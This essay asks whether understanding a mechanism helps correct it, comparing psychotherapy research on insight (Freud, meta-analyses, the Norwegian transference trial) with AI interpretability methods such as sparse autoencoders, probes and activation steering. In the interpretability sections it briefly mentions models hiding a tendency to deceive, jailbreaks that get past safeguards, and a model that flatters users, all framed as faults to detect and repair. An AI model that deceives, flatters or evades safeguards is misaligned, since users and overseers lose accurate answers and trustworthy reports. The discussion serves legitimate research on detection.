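# Does understanding a mechanism make it easier to correct, in minds and in AI models?

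## What does it mean to understand a mechanism, in a mind or in a model?

Psychotherapy treats psychological problems mainly through conversation, and many of its schools hold that patients improve once they understand what drives their problems. Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, and many of its practitioners expect faults in a model to be easier to repair once someone understands how the model produces them. Although the two ideas arose more than a century apart, both hold that finding the hidden cause of a problem should correct it, or at least make it easier to correct.

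### The assumption in 1895 and in 2025

The clinical version comes from two Viennese physicians, Breuer and Freud, who described their treatment of hysteria in *Studies on Hysteria* (1895). Doctors then applied that label mostly to women, for symptoms such as paralysis or chronic vomiting that had no organic cause they could find. Breuer and Freud hypnotized the patient, led her back to the time when a symptom had first appeared, and had her describe what had happened. They reported that each symptom "immediately and permanently disappeared" once she had remembered the event clearly, felt the emotion again, and put that emotion into words. Remembering without the emotion almost never had any effect, so even the earliest form of the claim required more than knowing a fact.

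They also considered the rival explanation that patients got better because they expected to. They answered that the first such case dated from 1881, before doctors had begun to think in terms of suggestion, and that its symptoms had separate causes and went away separately. The separate recoveries are some evidence against the rival explanation, since a general hope of relief should not relieve symptoms one at a time. But a patient who expects relief from whichever symptom her doctor is working on would show the same pattern, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations using case histories without a comparison group.

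Freud himself gave up the simple view that telling patients the cause of a neurosis would cure it. In *On Beginning the Treatment*, Freud (1913) recalled that early analysts had taken an "intellectualist view". When a parent or nurse could tell them about a forgotten childhood trauma, they hurried to pass the facts on to the patient, certain that the neurosis would soon end, but it did not. One mother told Freud of a sexual experience that her daughter had completely forgotten. Every time he repeated the story to the girl, she had a hysterical attack and then forgot the story again. He had already written, in a 1910 essay in his *Collected Papers*, that telling patients about their unconscious does as much for their symptoms as handing out menus does for hunger in a famine. He now thought that the illness was kept going by resistance, the inner forces that had pushed the knowledge out of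 mind and still held it there. He still saw some use in telling patients, because once they had overcome the resistance, the information started a process of thought that eventually reached the unconscious memory.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that many risks of AI come from the opacity of the models and "would be much easier to address if the models were interpretable". Developers could then look for a tendency to deceive that a model's behaviour would hide, he argued, and might systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) instead of having to discover each one by trial, as they do now. He compared the finished method to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again.

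In that picture, the drug provides the cure, not the scan, and the drug stands for ordinary training techniques. Amodei advises developers to be very hesitant about training a model directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools would then stop being an independent check. He also grants that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value. His case is therefore stronger for detection than for repair. Anthropic's interpretability team page, as of late 2026, also emphasises detection, with the stated goal of explaining models' behaviour and using the explanation to identify problems that are hard to see from outside.

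### What therapists mean by insight

Psychiatrists and psychotherapists use the word "insight" for different things. Lewis (1934), in *The psychopathology of insight*, provisionally defined it for medicine as "a correct attitude to a morbid change in oneself". In this sense, a man who hears voices has insight if he recognizes that he is ill. Lewis noted a rarer usage, "psychological insight", for a patient's grasp of the motives and origins of his symptoms. A patient can have the first kind without any of the second if, for example, he knows that his hand-washing is a disorder but has no idea what keeps it going.

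Psychological insight is the kind that therapists expect to produce change. *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy* (Jennissen et al., 2018) defines it as patients' understanding of how past and present experience, typical relationship patterns, emotions and symptoms are connected. A patient has some insight in this sense if she notices that her headaches come on after visits to her mother, and that she behaves towards her manager as she once did at home.

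Therapists have long suspected that such knowledge can have no effect. *The Problem of Insight* (Nagera, 1978) reports that Reid and Finesinger called an insight intellectual if none of the things the patient connects is an emotion, and emotional if a relevant emotion is part of what the patient grasps. They reserved "dynamic" for insight that breaks through repression and makes an unconscious wish conscious. Richfield, whom Nagera also cites, borrowed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's distinction between knowing facts about a thing and being directly acquainted with it. A patient can report "I was afraid of my father" as a fact, like a date in history, without feeling the fear.

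The distinction is plausible, but it also lets anyone who defends insight as a cure explain away failures. If a patient understands and does not improve, the therapist can always say that the insight was merely intellectual. The claim can be tested only if someone rates the kind of insight before knowing whether the patient improved.

Grosse Holtforth and colleagues (2006) define insight much more widely, as "the acquisition of new understanding" through any technique, and argue that most cognitive-behavioural therapists help their clients gain it. McAleavey and Castonguay (2013) describe how the concept spread from psychodynamic therapy to other therapies, until many scholars came to regard new self-understanding as a principle of change common to all of them. It is hard to imagine a successful treatment without any insight in this wide sense, so the narrower definition is more useful for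 asking whether insight helps treatment succeed.

Psychodynamic therapy, which grew out of Freud's psychoanalysis, aims to identify recurring patterns in the patient's feelings and relationships, including the relationship with the therapist. Its characteristic tool is the interpretation, in which the therapist offers the patient an explanation of a feeling, pattern or symptom. In cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), the patient learns to notice automatic negative thoughts, checks them against the evidence and tries out different ways of acting. Exposure therapy, which CBT practitioners often use for anxiety, has the patient face a feared object or situation repeatedly until the fear weakens or the patient sees that the expected disaster doesn't happen. It doesn't require a theory of where the fear came from. Therapists of any school may also draw up a case formulation, a hypothesis about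 what causes and maintains a particular patient's problems.

In practice the schools overlap. McWilliams, in *Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy*, reports a colleague's view that they differ by degree, like settings on a dimmer switch rather than an on/off button. The psychoanalyst Paul Dewald, in *Effective Principles of Psychotherapy*, says new experience is crucial in psychoanalysis too, though he thinks it occurs mainly between patient and analyst. A trial that compares psychodynamic therapy with CBT therefore compares more insight work with less, and the two treatments also differ in many other ways.

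### What engineers can see and change inside a language model

A language model predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from the text so far. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

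*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes two parts of a layer in a language model. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, so researchers can split the final prediction into contributions from individual components.

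Nobody designs these contributions by hand. Early interpretability researchers hoped to identify them by studying single neurons, the smallest units of the network, and sometimes could. But most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things. Amodei explains this by superposition, which means that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that appear to represent a recognizable concept.

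The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In simplified notation it computes

a = σ(xE + b) and x̂ = aD + c

Here E and D are weight matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a simple function applied to each number. The list a gives the strength of each feature, each row of D is the direction for one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Anthropic's researchers extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet with this method, and Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. People, or another AI model, label a feature by looking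 at the inputs that activate it, so the label is a hypothesis.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Researchers collect the activations from inputs they have already labelled, such as true and false sentences. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it. Researchers therefore often follow a probe with a causal test, as Zhang and colleagues note. They set a component to zero, or replace its activations with ones from a different input, and measure how much the output changes. This kind of work is called localization, and it aims to find which parts of a model carry or produce a given fact or behaviour.

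Steering changes behaviour by altering activations while the model runs. The most common form adds a vector:

h' = h + αv

In this formula, h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is a direction that researchers associate with some concept or behaviour, α sets how strongly v is applied, and h' is the vector that replaces h. If h were (2, 0, 1), v were (0, 1, 0) and α were 3, the next layer would receive (2, 3, 1). Real vectors have thousands of entries. The direction v may come from a sparse autoencoder, or from subtracting the average activation on inputs without some property from the average on inputs with it. A negative α moves h in the opposite direction. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and released the result as "Golden Gate Claude", which brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The intervention doesn't change the weights, so the effect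 ends when the engineer stops applying it.

Lasting changes to a model require changing its weights. Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer on a chosen matter and otherwise behaves the same. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. An engineer can do it without a theory of how the model works inside, because the engineer only supplies examples of the wanted behaviour and the training procedure determines which weights to change. Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge. An engineer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous chemical instructions could in principle try any of these methods, even without knowing how the model stores the chemistry.

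### Who does the understanding

Freud remarked in 1912 that an analyst knowing something is not the same as the patient knowing it. When AI models are included, the one who understands a mechanism could be the patient, the therapist, the engineer or the model itself.

The engineer's position is much closer to the therapist's than to the patient's. Engineer and therapist both work from outside the system, form a hypothesis about what maintains the fault, and choose an intervention based on it. Therapists call this hypothesis a case formulation, and it is the closest clinical equivalent of an interpretability finding. Evidence that patients benefit from insight is little evidence that engineers benefit from interpretability, although people who compare the fields can easily infer one from the other.

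A model would be like an insightful patient if it had accurate information about its own processing, in a form that affected what it did. Whether any model's statements about itself reflect such information is a separate empirical question. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may yield something but is plainly unreliable. Patients have at least one advantage over models, though they can misread it. Lewis stressed that patients experience a change in themselves directly, which no observer does, in addition to the outward signs that everybody can see. For a model the situation is almost reversed, since engineers can record every activation, while the model's own account may have little to do with those activations.

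### How understanding and change might be related

Suppose a man who panics in lifts realises during therapy that the panic began after his father collapsed in one, and he now rides lifts without trouble. Perhaps this insight calmed him, and he then started riding. If so, the insight was a mediator, a variable through which the treatment produced its effect. But his therapist may instead have coaxed him into a lift first, where nothing bad happened, and only once he was calm could he think about his father. Goldfried, in *Toward the delineation of therapeutic change principles*, assumes something like this second order when he mentions in passing that clients change their view of the world as a result of corrective experiences.

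The insight and the improvement may also share a cause. Trusting his therapist might have made him both braver about lifts and readier to talk about his father, without either change producing the other. Or the panic may have been fading anyway, and the insight, true or false, played no part. Jennissen and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.31 between insight and outcome, but we can't tell from that correlation alone whether insight is a mediator or a by-product.

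The same possibilities exist for a model. An engineer may find a feature behind a fault, suppress it and see the fault disappear. She may instead fine-tune the model first and work out afterwards what the training changed. A team that spends months on one fault may end up with both a better explanation and better training examples, and it may be the examples that fixed the fault. It is also possible that the explanation contributed nothing and that a random vector of the same length would have changed the behaviour just as much. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the intervention with a baseline, which is a simpler method or a random control.

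Finding a fault, explaining it and repairing it are also separate tasks. A user who notices that a model flatters people has found a fault but hasn't explained it. A researcher may trace the flattery to particular components but be unable to remove it without harming something else, and a developer may train it away without learning what produced it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues makes part of this distinction by sorting methods into localizing, which they liken to diagnosis, and steering, which they class as intervention. They add that some operations serve both purposes. Setting a component to zero, for example, can be used to learn what the component does or to get rid of the behaviour.

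### Where patients and models differ

A model can be an almost ideal experimental subject. An engineer can copy it, give both copies the same input, intervene on one and attribute any difference in output to the intervention. A therapist can't see how the same patient would have done without treatment, so psychotherapy researchers compare average outcomes between groups of different people. Amodei recommends interpretability to neuroscientists partly because it is so much easier to get data from artificial networks than from brains. Even with complete data, though, most of any large model remains unexplained.

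An engineer can also change a model's mechanism directly. Freud compared a patient who stays ill after being told the truth to a country whose justice ministry has ordered leniency for young offenders, but whose local magistrates have not heard of the order or prefer their own judgement. An engineer who edits weights does not have to rely on instructions being followed. However, the procedure does not protect the rest of the model, so an edit aimed at one behaviour may disturb others.

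Patients take part in their treatment. Freud thought the main force behind recovery was the patient's suffering and wish to be cured, and that patients used the analyst's explanations only as far as their attachment to the analyst allowed. Patients can reject an explanation, act on it, or feel better because an expert has offered one, even if it is wrong. An engineer's private theory about a model doesn't affect the model until she acts on it, so its practical value depends on whether it leads her to a better intervention than she would have chosen without it.

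## Does insight come before a patient's improvement or after it?

If insight helps patients recover, patients who gain more of it should improve more, and they should gain it before they improve. More than twenty studies have tested the first prediction. Far fewer have tested the second, because researchers have to measure both insight and symptoms several times during treatment. Most studies of the second prediction are small.

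### How closely insight and improvement go together

The correlation of 0.31 comes from *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, the first meta-analysis of the question. Its researchers screened 12,780 titles and abstracts and included 22 studies, covering 1,112 patients. These studies yielded 23 correlations because one trial reported a separate correlation for each of its two therapies.

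A correlation of 0.31 means that differences in insight go along with about 10% of the variation in outcome (0.31² = 0.096). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of the patients with above-average insight will also have an above-average outcome, compared with 40% of the other patients. This correlation is respectable for psychotherapy research and similar to the one between outcome and the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist. It is much too weak to predict how a particular patient will do.

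The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.40, so the average correlation is very unlikely to be zero. But the results vary a lot, and 11 of the 23 correlations were not statistically significant on their own. Small samples explain some of this (one study had 12 patients), but the researchers also estimated that the true correlation differs between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.19. On that estimate, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.59 in psychodynamic therapies and from −0.08 to 0.34 in CBT, but there were too few studies to test whether the type of therapy makes a difference.

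The studies also used 18 different measures of insight and 27 different outcome scales. Six studies relied on patients' own reports of their insight, and the other 16 on ratings by clinicians. In about half of the studies, the researchers saw a notable risk of biased results, for reasons such as the same person rating both insight and outcome. A therapist who feels that a patient is doing well may rate both highly. No study reported using blind ratings of insight to guard against its own researchers' preferences.

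The 23 correlations come from four designs, which differ in how much they can tell us about cause and effect.

| What the study correlated | Number of correlations | What else could explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Insight and outcome in the same session | 5 | Either may have come first, or a good session may have raised both |
| Insight and a later outcome | 3 | The more insightful patients may have been less ill from the start |
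| Insight and change in outcome | 6 | The more insightful patients may have other advantages that help them improve |
| Change in insight and change in outcome | 9 | If both changed over the same months, either may have come first |

The last design is the most rigorous, because it at least asks whether patients who gained insight also got better.

### What it would take to call insight a mediator

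The meta-analysis lists five conditions that researchers would have to meet before calling insight a mediator:

1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment increases insight.
3. Patients whose insight increases more also improve more.
4. The effect of treatment on outcome shrinks or disappears once the statistical model includes insight.
5. Insight changes before the outcome does.

A correlation between insight and outcome is relevant only to the third condition. Researchers need a comparison treatment or an untreated group to meet the first two conditions, and repeated measurements to meet the fifth.

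The fourth condition is easiest to see in a formula. Let c be the whole effect of a treatment on the outcome, a its effect on insight, and b the difference in outcome that goes with one extra point of insight among patients who had the same treatment. In the simplest model,

c = c' + ab

where ab is the part of the effect that runs through insight and c' is the rest. Suppose a therapy lowers depression scores by 6 points more than a waiting list does and raises insight by 2 points, and that each point of insight goes with a depression score 1.5 points lower. Then ab is 3, and half of the therapy's effect seems to run through insight.

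The estimate of b, the effect of insight on improvement, is the least reliable of the three. If researchers assign patients to treatments at random, they can trust their estimates of a and c, but they haven't randomized which patients gain insight. If patients who trust their therapist both understand more and feel better, the estimate of b will be too large because it will include some of the benefit of trust. Measuring insight before improvement doesn't entirely solve this problem, since the trust may have come before both.

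Høglend, whose group in Norway has studied a technique meant to increase insight, makes a similar point in *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy* (2018), an editorial on the meta-analysis. The editorial calls a correlation with outcome necessary but not sufficient, and applies the same caution to the alliance and to the brain changes that accompany recovery.

Other proposed mechanisms are also largely unproven. In *Understanding how and why psychotherapy leads to change*, Kazdin (2009) wrote that we do not know why therapy leads to change, despite the attention given to the question. Cuijpers (2019) still found that no model of how therapies work had sufficient empirical support. The lack of proof is therefore a weak argument against insight in particular.

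### Studies that measured insight first

The most careful test of which comes first is *Insight as a mechanism of change in dynamic therapy* (Jennissen, Connolly Gibbons and colleagues, 2021), which followed 100 patients with depression at a community mental health centre in Pennsylvania. An earlier trial had randomly assigned them to cognitive therapy, a form of CBT, or to a short psychodynamic therapy that concentrates on one troublesome relationship pattern. For example, a patient may long for her partner's care but be so sure of rejection that she comes across as cold, and he then turns away. The therapist helps her see the pattern, where it came from and what she contributes to it. Patients could have up to 16 sessions and attended about ten on average.

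Three graduate students listened to recordings of the sessions and rated how well each patient understood such patterns. Nobody told them which therapy they were hearing, although they may often have guessed. Clinicians rated the patients' depression at the start, after two months and after five months. The researchers could then check whether insight gained in the first two months predicted how far depression fell over the next three.

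In dynamic therapy, each extra point of early insight went with a further fall of 5.6 points on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. If early insight made no difference, a result at least this strong would turn up about 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035), which is below the conventional 5% threshold for significance. But patients in dynamic therapy gained only about 0.2 points of insight in those two months. For a typical patient, that corresponds to a fall of roughly one point on a scale where the group started at about 22. In cognitive therapy, each extra point of insight went with a fall of only 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.88).

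When Jennissen and colleagues directly compared the effect of insight in dynamic and cognitive therapy, the difference was not significant (p = 0.125). The effect was significant in dynamic therapy and not in cognitive therapy, but that does not show that insight works only in the former. The estimate for cognitive therapy was so imprecise that the data are compatible with an effect almost as large as the one in dynamic therapy.

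A delayed effect would also have been hard to detect in the cognitive group. Its average depression score fell from 20.1 to 15.0 in the first two months and by only 1.4 points after that, so there was little later improvement for early insight to predict. In the dynamic group, most of the improvement came after month two.

Without a difference between the groups, the role of insight in improvement remains unclear. Insight would be a plausible active ingredient of dynamic therapy if it predicted improvement only where therapists work towards it. If it predicts improvement in any therapy, it could be an ingredient that all therapies share, or just a sign that a patient is doing well. With both groups combined, the link between insight and later improvement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.09). The study's evidence that insight comes first therefore comes from 54 patients, with a p-value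 not far below the usual threshold.

The result also calls for caution because the researchers had to leave out more than half of the 237 patients randomized in the original trial, many of whom had dropped out early. Their model adjusted for depression at the start of treatment but not for how much it changed in the first two months. If a patient began to feel better in week three, spoke more insightfully in week eight, and kept improving, her data would make insight look like the cause.

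Gains in insight were unrelated to falls in depression over the same period, which counts against that explanation. If early relief had been producing the insight, patients whose depression fell more should also have gained more insight. The researchers suggest that insight takes time to work, because a patient who sees the pattern still has to behave differently and find that other people respond differently. This is a reasonable reading, although they had too few patients to test whether relief also leads to later insight.

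The trial also gives some evidence that patients can improve without this kind of insight. In cognitive therapy, the average insight rating rose from 0.75 at the beginning to 0.81 near the end, while depression scores fell by about a third.

Kallestad and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2010. They studied 49 patients with avoidant, dependent or obsessive-compulsive personality disorders who were assigned to dynamic or cognitive therapy in a trial. According to Jennissen and colleagues, insight gained between sessions 6 and 36 predicted improvement in symptoms and relationships two years later, but only in dynamic therapy. Nobody tested whether this link differed between the two groups. With about 25 patients in each, such a test would probably have missed all but a very large difference.

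Connolly Gibbons, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2009), in *Unique and Common Mechanisms of Change across Cognitive and Dynamic Psychotherapies*, compared self-understanding, new coping skills and a better view of oneself as possible mechanisms of change in several types of therapy. According to Kabrel and Aru (2025), in *Becoming Aware Through Internal Exploration*, patients who gained more self-understanding during treatment also became less depressed over the same period, and their anxiety fell more in the six months after treatment ended. The second result is more informative, because the gain in self-understanding came before the fall in anxiety and the researchers controlled for symptom changes during treatment. But the patients rated their own self-understanding, and people who are getting better may well come to believe that they understand themselves.

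Results from the Munich Psychotherapy Study fit better with the view that insight is an ingredient of all therapies. Researchers rated insight in 242 mid-treatment sessions with 67 depressed patients, who were in psychoanalysis, psychodynamic therapy or CBT. Patients with higher ratings had fewer depressive symptoms at a three-year follow-up, whichever therapy they had received, but their general distress was no lower. Because the study used patients' level of insight in mid-treatment, not how much they had gained since starting, some may have had that insight before therapy began.

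### Gaining insight and having it already

A patient's initial insight and her gains in insight can relate to improvement in opposite ways. In *Insight as a Dual-Perspective Construct*, Front, Yaffe-Herbst and colleagues (2021) studied 393 patients at an Israeli university's counselling centre. Each patient and a professional evaluator rated the patient's self-understanding, and the researchers looked at what happened when the two ratings agreed. Patients with more insight at the start generally had fewer symptoms, but those with less insight improved more in therapy, perhaps because they had more symptoms to lose. Larger gains in insight went with larger improvements, but the researchers treat this finding as exploratory because only 36 patients came back for a second interview.

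Researchers with enough measurements can separate the two by splitting each insight score into two parts:

xᵢₜ = x̄ᵢ + (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)

Here xᵢₜ is the insight of patient i in session t, and x̄ᵢ is her average over all sessions. Patients' averages differ for many reasons, such as education or how ill they are. The part in brackets compares the patient with herself, so it shows whether she does better after sessions in which she understood more than usual. This comparison removes every stable difference between patients, but not things that change from week to week. For example, a patient who starts sleeping better may show more insight and less depression because of the sleep alone.

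Front and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Kivlighan and colleagues, one of the few to track patients' insight from session to session. It found that when a patient's insight rose in one session, the patient's main complaints were milder at the next. Insight came before improvement over this short interval, but the study had only 12 patients.

*The anger–depression mechanism in dynamic therapy* also links one session to the next, finding that patients who felt more anger during a session were less depressed at the following one. This effect seemed to come through greater insight in patients with few personality problems, and through a stronger alliance with the therapist in those with more severe problems. If that holds up, insight may help some patients much more than others, which could explain part of the wide spread in the meta-analysis. Emotion matters here as well as understanding,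 as it did for Breuer and Freud.

### Evidence that improvement can come first

The meta-analysis raises the possibility that relief from symptoms lets patients reflect on themselves more openly. This is plausible for depression, which makes it hard to concentrate and tends to turn self-reflection into self-criticism.

Some patients say they needed some relief from their symptoms before therapy could help. *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depression* (Malkomsen, Røssberg and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with ten patients in Oslo shortly after they finished CBT. One woman felt that therapy could not reach her, and that she could not use the forms for analysing her thoughts, until she started taking an antidepressant. Another said that sleeping properly, with the help of melatonin, was essential for the therapy to work.

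A third patient found his homework distressing at first because he wasn't aware of his own thinking. He came to trust the therapist, who pointed out when he seemed to be feeling something. He gradually learned to notice his feelings himself, and he saw the value of the homework only after that. Insight here means awareness of one's thoughts and feelings, which is broader than the definition in the meta-analysis. When the interviewer asked patients how they had become more aware, they found it very hard to answer, and one could only say "it's just a process".

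Ten patients' recollections of their treatment can't establish whether insight or improvement came first, and patients who don't know how they gained an insight may not know when they gained it either. But none of the ten described a simple sequence, and their accounts make it unlikely that the order is the same for everyone.

Depression sometimes improves suddenly, which gives researchers another way to study whether insight comes before or after improvement. In 1999, Tang and DeRubeis described sudden gains in cognitive therapy for depression, which are large improvements in symptoms between one session and the next. If a patient's depression drops sharply between the fifth and sixth sessions, researchers can check the recording of the fifth for what might have set off the gain. Tang and DeRubeis found more changes in patients' beliefs in the sessions just before a gain than in comparison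 sessions, and argued that these changes triggered the gains. They also found further changes in belief after the gains, and described the result as an upward spiral. On their account, new understanding comes both before and after improvement.

Later work has supported the existence of sudden gains more firmly than this explanation of them. Vittengl and colleagues reported in 2005 that sudden gains also occurred in patients taking placebo pills, who had no cognitive therapy to change their beliefs. Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues, including Tang, wrote in *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (2021) that the frequency and clinical impact of sudden gains are well established, but that relatively few researchers have tried to identify what leads to them. Even if changed beliefs do trigger sudden gains, that supports insight only in the widest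 sense of the word, because a patient who stops believing that he is a failure hasn't necessarily understood why he believed it.

Exposure therapy is a useful test of whether improvement can come before insight, because it doesn't rely on insight into the fear's origins. In *Concentrated ERP for Patients With Difficult-to-Treat OCD*, Tjelle, Hansen and colleagues (2025) studied 163 Norwegian adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with this disorder have intrusive, frightening thoughts and try to ward off the danger with rituals such as washing or checking. All of the patients had either not responded to earlier exposure therapy or relapsed after it. In the study, they spent four consecutive days in an intensive version, facing their fears without performing the rituals.

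Insight here meant recognizing that the fears are unfounded and the rituals excessive, which is closer to Lewis's psychiatric sense than to understanding the origins of a problem. Clinicians rated it on a single item from 0 (excellent) to 4 (delusional). The average improved from 0.59 before treatment to 0.33 after it, then worsened to 0.48 at three months and 0.53 at twelve. Symptoms fell from 27.0 to 12.4 on a 40-point scale and had risen only to 14.4 a year later. On average, patients kept most of their relief but lost about three quarters of their gain in insight, so the relief probably did not depend on keeping that insight. The averages are limited evidence, though, because 58% of the patients already had the best possible insight score before treatment and could not improve on it.

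The differences between patients give more support to the idea that insight helps them improve. Those whose insight improved more during the four days had milder symptoms three and twelve months later, even after the researchers adjusted for how much their symptoms had improved during treatment. Tjelle and colleagues suggest that insight may be part of how exposure works, but add that it could equally be a by-product of getting better. They measured insight and symptoms only before and after the four days, so their data can't settle the question. A patient who touches a door handle, doesn't wash and stays healthy may at the same moment lose some of her fear and learn that it was unfounded.

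## Does therapy that seeks insight do better than therapy that does not?

Researchers can randomly assign patients to therapy that seeks insight, though they cannot ensure that the patients gain it. If insight helps patients recover, those assigned to this therapy should do better on average than those whose therapists spend the time on something else. Few trials have tested this directly, and most of them compare treatments that also differ in other ways.

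### Why counting interpretations is not enough

Interpretation is the therapist's main tool for producing insight, so many researchers have counted interpretations and checked whether patients who heard more did better. *Is the Use of Interpretations Associated With Treatment Outcome?* (Zilcha-Mano, Keefe and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of the question, combined 16 such results from 897 patients. The correlation was −0.23, meaning that patients who heard more interpretations tended to end up with fewer symptoms. This accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcome. According to *Association Between Interpretations and Psychotherapy Outcome*, a summary of the paper on the educational website Simply Psychology, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.36 to −0.11, and 14 of the 16 studies measured how much therapists interpreted, not how well.

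Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues (2023), largely the same team, got less favourable results in *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes*. They sorted individual findings instead of averaging them, and counted nine positive, 19 neutral and three negative for outcome at the end of treatment. They left out studies that measured psychodynamic technique in general, which the meta-analysis had included. This may explain part of the difference, but small samples probably explain more. A study needs about 145 patients to detect a correlation of 0.23 reliably, and seven of the 12 studies in the count had fewer than half that many. Many of the neutral findings could therefore reflect real effects that the studies were too small to detect.

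Neither approach can show that interpretations cause improvement, because therapists choose what to say to each patient. In one study in the review, by Lilliengren and colleagues, therapists interpreted more in ten cases that ended badly than in ten that ended well. The interpretations may have done harm, or the therapists may have tried one explanation after another because their patients were not improving. If therapists instead offer more interpretations to patients who seem receptive to them, the bias could make interpretations look more helpful than they are.

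We also can't assume that interpretations produce insight. In another study in the review, Hill and colleagues (2020) analysed 18 sessions from three courses of therapy with trainee therapists. Patients showed no more insight after an interpretation than after an open question that invited them to think about what their feelings might mean.

Random assignment deals with the problem of therapists' choices because receptive and stuck patients are equally likely to end up in either group, as are patients who differ in ways nobody has thought to measure. A difference in average outcome too large to be explained by chance must then come from the treatments.

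### The Norwegian experiment

Høglend's group ran the first experiment of this kind on a specific type of interpretation. Psychodynamic therapists believe that patients transfer expectations from earlier relationships onto the therapist, which they call transference. A transference interpretation points out such a pattern between patient and therapist. *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Høglend, Amlo and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a patient who gets headaches because a colleague is not doing her share of the work. Any dynamic therapist might suggest that the headache builds up because the patient finds it hard to complain. A therapist who works with transference might add that perhaps the patient also feels the therapist isn't doing his share.

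The trial, known as the First Experimental Study of Transference-interpretations (FEST), randomly assigned 100 outpatients to a year of weekly dynamic therapy with or without such interpretations. Most had depression or anxiety, and nearly half had a personality disorder. The same seven therapists treated both groups, after training for up to four years to deliver both therapies equally well. They made one to three transference interpretations per session in one group, but avoided them in the other and interpreted the patient's relationships outside therapy instead.

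Clinicians who didn't know which group each patient was in listened to 447 sessions to check that the therapists had followed instructions. On a scale that runs to 20, the use of transference techniques averaged 8.1 in the transference group and 0.9 in the comparison group. The comparison group got slightly more interpretation of relationships outside therapy. FEST therefore compares two ways of seeking insight, and its results can't show how either group would have done in a therapy that didn't seek insight.

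Both groups improved a great deal, and Høglend and colleagues found no significant difference between them on any of four outcome measures. They had enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference (0.55 standard deviations), so they could have missed a small average benefit.

Before treatment, the team had also rated each patient's "quality of object relations", meaning how far the patient had formed stable, mutual relationships over a lifetime. Among the 44 patients with poorer relationship histories, those who received transference interpretations ended treatment 3.2 points higher on the team's 100-point scales of psychological functioning than those who did not, a moderate effect (0.54 standard deviations). The other 55 patients did slightly worse with transference interpretations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Høglend and colleagues had expected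 patients with better relationship histories to benefit more. They shared clinicians' long-held view that transference interpretations made other patients too anxious in brief therapy.

This finding is interesting but not secure. The researchers chose relationship history as a possible influence in advance, so a chance result is less likely than if they had searched through many patient characteristics. But they predicted the opposite direction, and the subgroup result (p = 0.08) was significant only under their lenient 10% threshold. The advantage appeared in clinicians' ratings but not in patients' own reports of their interpersonal problems. The functioning scales also include a rating of insight, so a treatment that raised only insight would have scored as a partial success.

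The team followed the patients for three more years. In the subgroup with poorer histories, the advantage fell from 3.0 points a year after treatment to 2.2 points after three years, when it was no longer significant. Additional treatment may have narrowed the gap, since eight of the 19 comparison patients in this subgroup had more psychotherapy during those years, compared with five of the 25 who had received transference interpretations.

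Researchers have since divided the same patients in further ways. *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* (Siegel, Binder and colleagues, 2020) reports a large benefit for women with poorer relationship histories. The benefit could be real, but with only 100 patients, each further division makes the groups smaller and adds another opportunity for a chance result.

### Did insight produce the benefit?

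The Norwegian data also allowed a better test of whether insight mediates improvement than the correlational studies did. *The Mediating Role of Insight for Long-Term Improvements in Psychodynamic Therapy* (Johansson, Høglend and colleagues, 2010) examined why patients with poor relationship histories and personality problems had done better with transference interpretations. These patients gained more insight during the treatment year, and the gain statistically accounted for their better relationships over the following years.

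Hersoug (2011) concluded that better self-insight can explain much of the long-term effect of psychotherapy. The report, *Tolkning av overføringer gir innsikt og langtidseffekt* ("Interpretation of transference gives insight and long-term effect"), appeared in the Norwegian psychologists' journal. According to a caption in it, interpreting transference can as much as double the effect of therapy. That can only refer to the patients with poorer histories, because the two groups as a whole did equally well.

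Random assignment makes it likely that the interpretations caused the gain in insight. It doesn't show that insight caused the better relationships, because the interpretations might also have made these patients feel safer with another person. The same clinicians rated both insight and relationships.

Johansson and colleagues linked insight gained during treatment to functioning years later, but we can't tell from this whether the insight came before the improvement. The advantage in overall functioning was already there when treatment ended and did not grow afterwards, so the insight and most of the benefit emerged during the same year.

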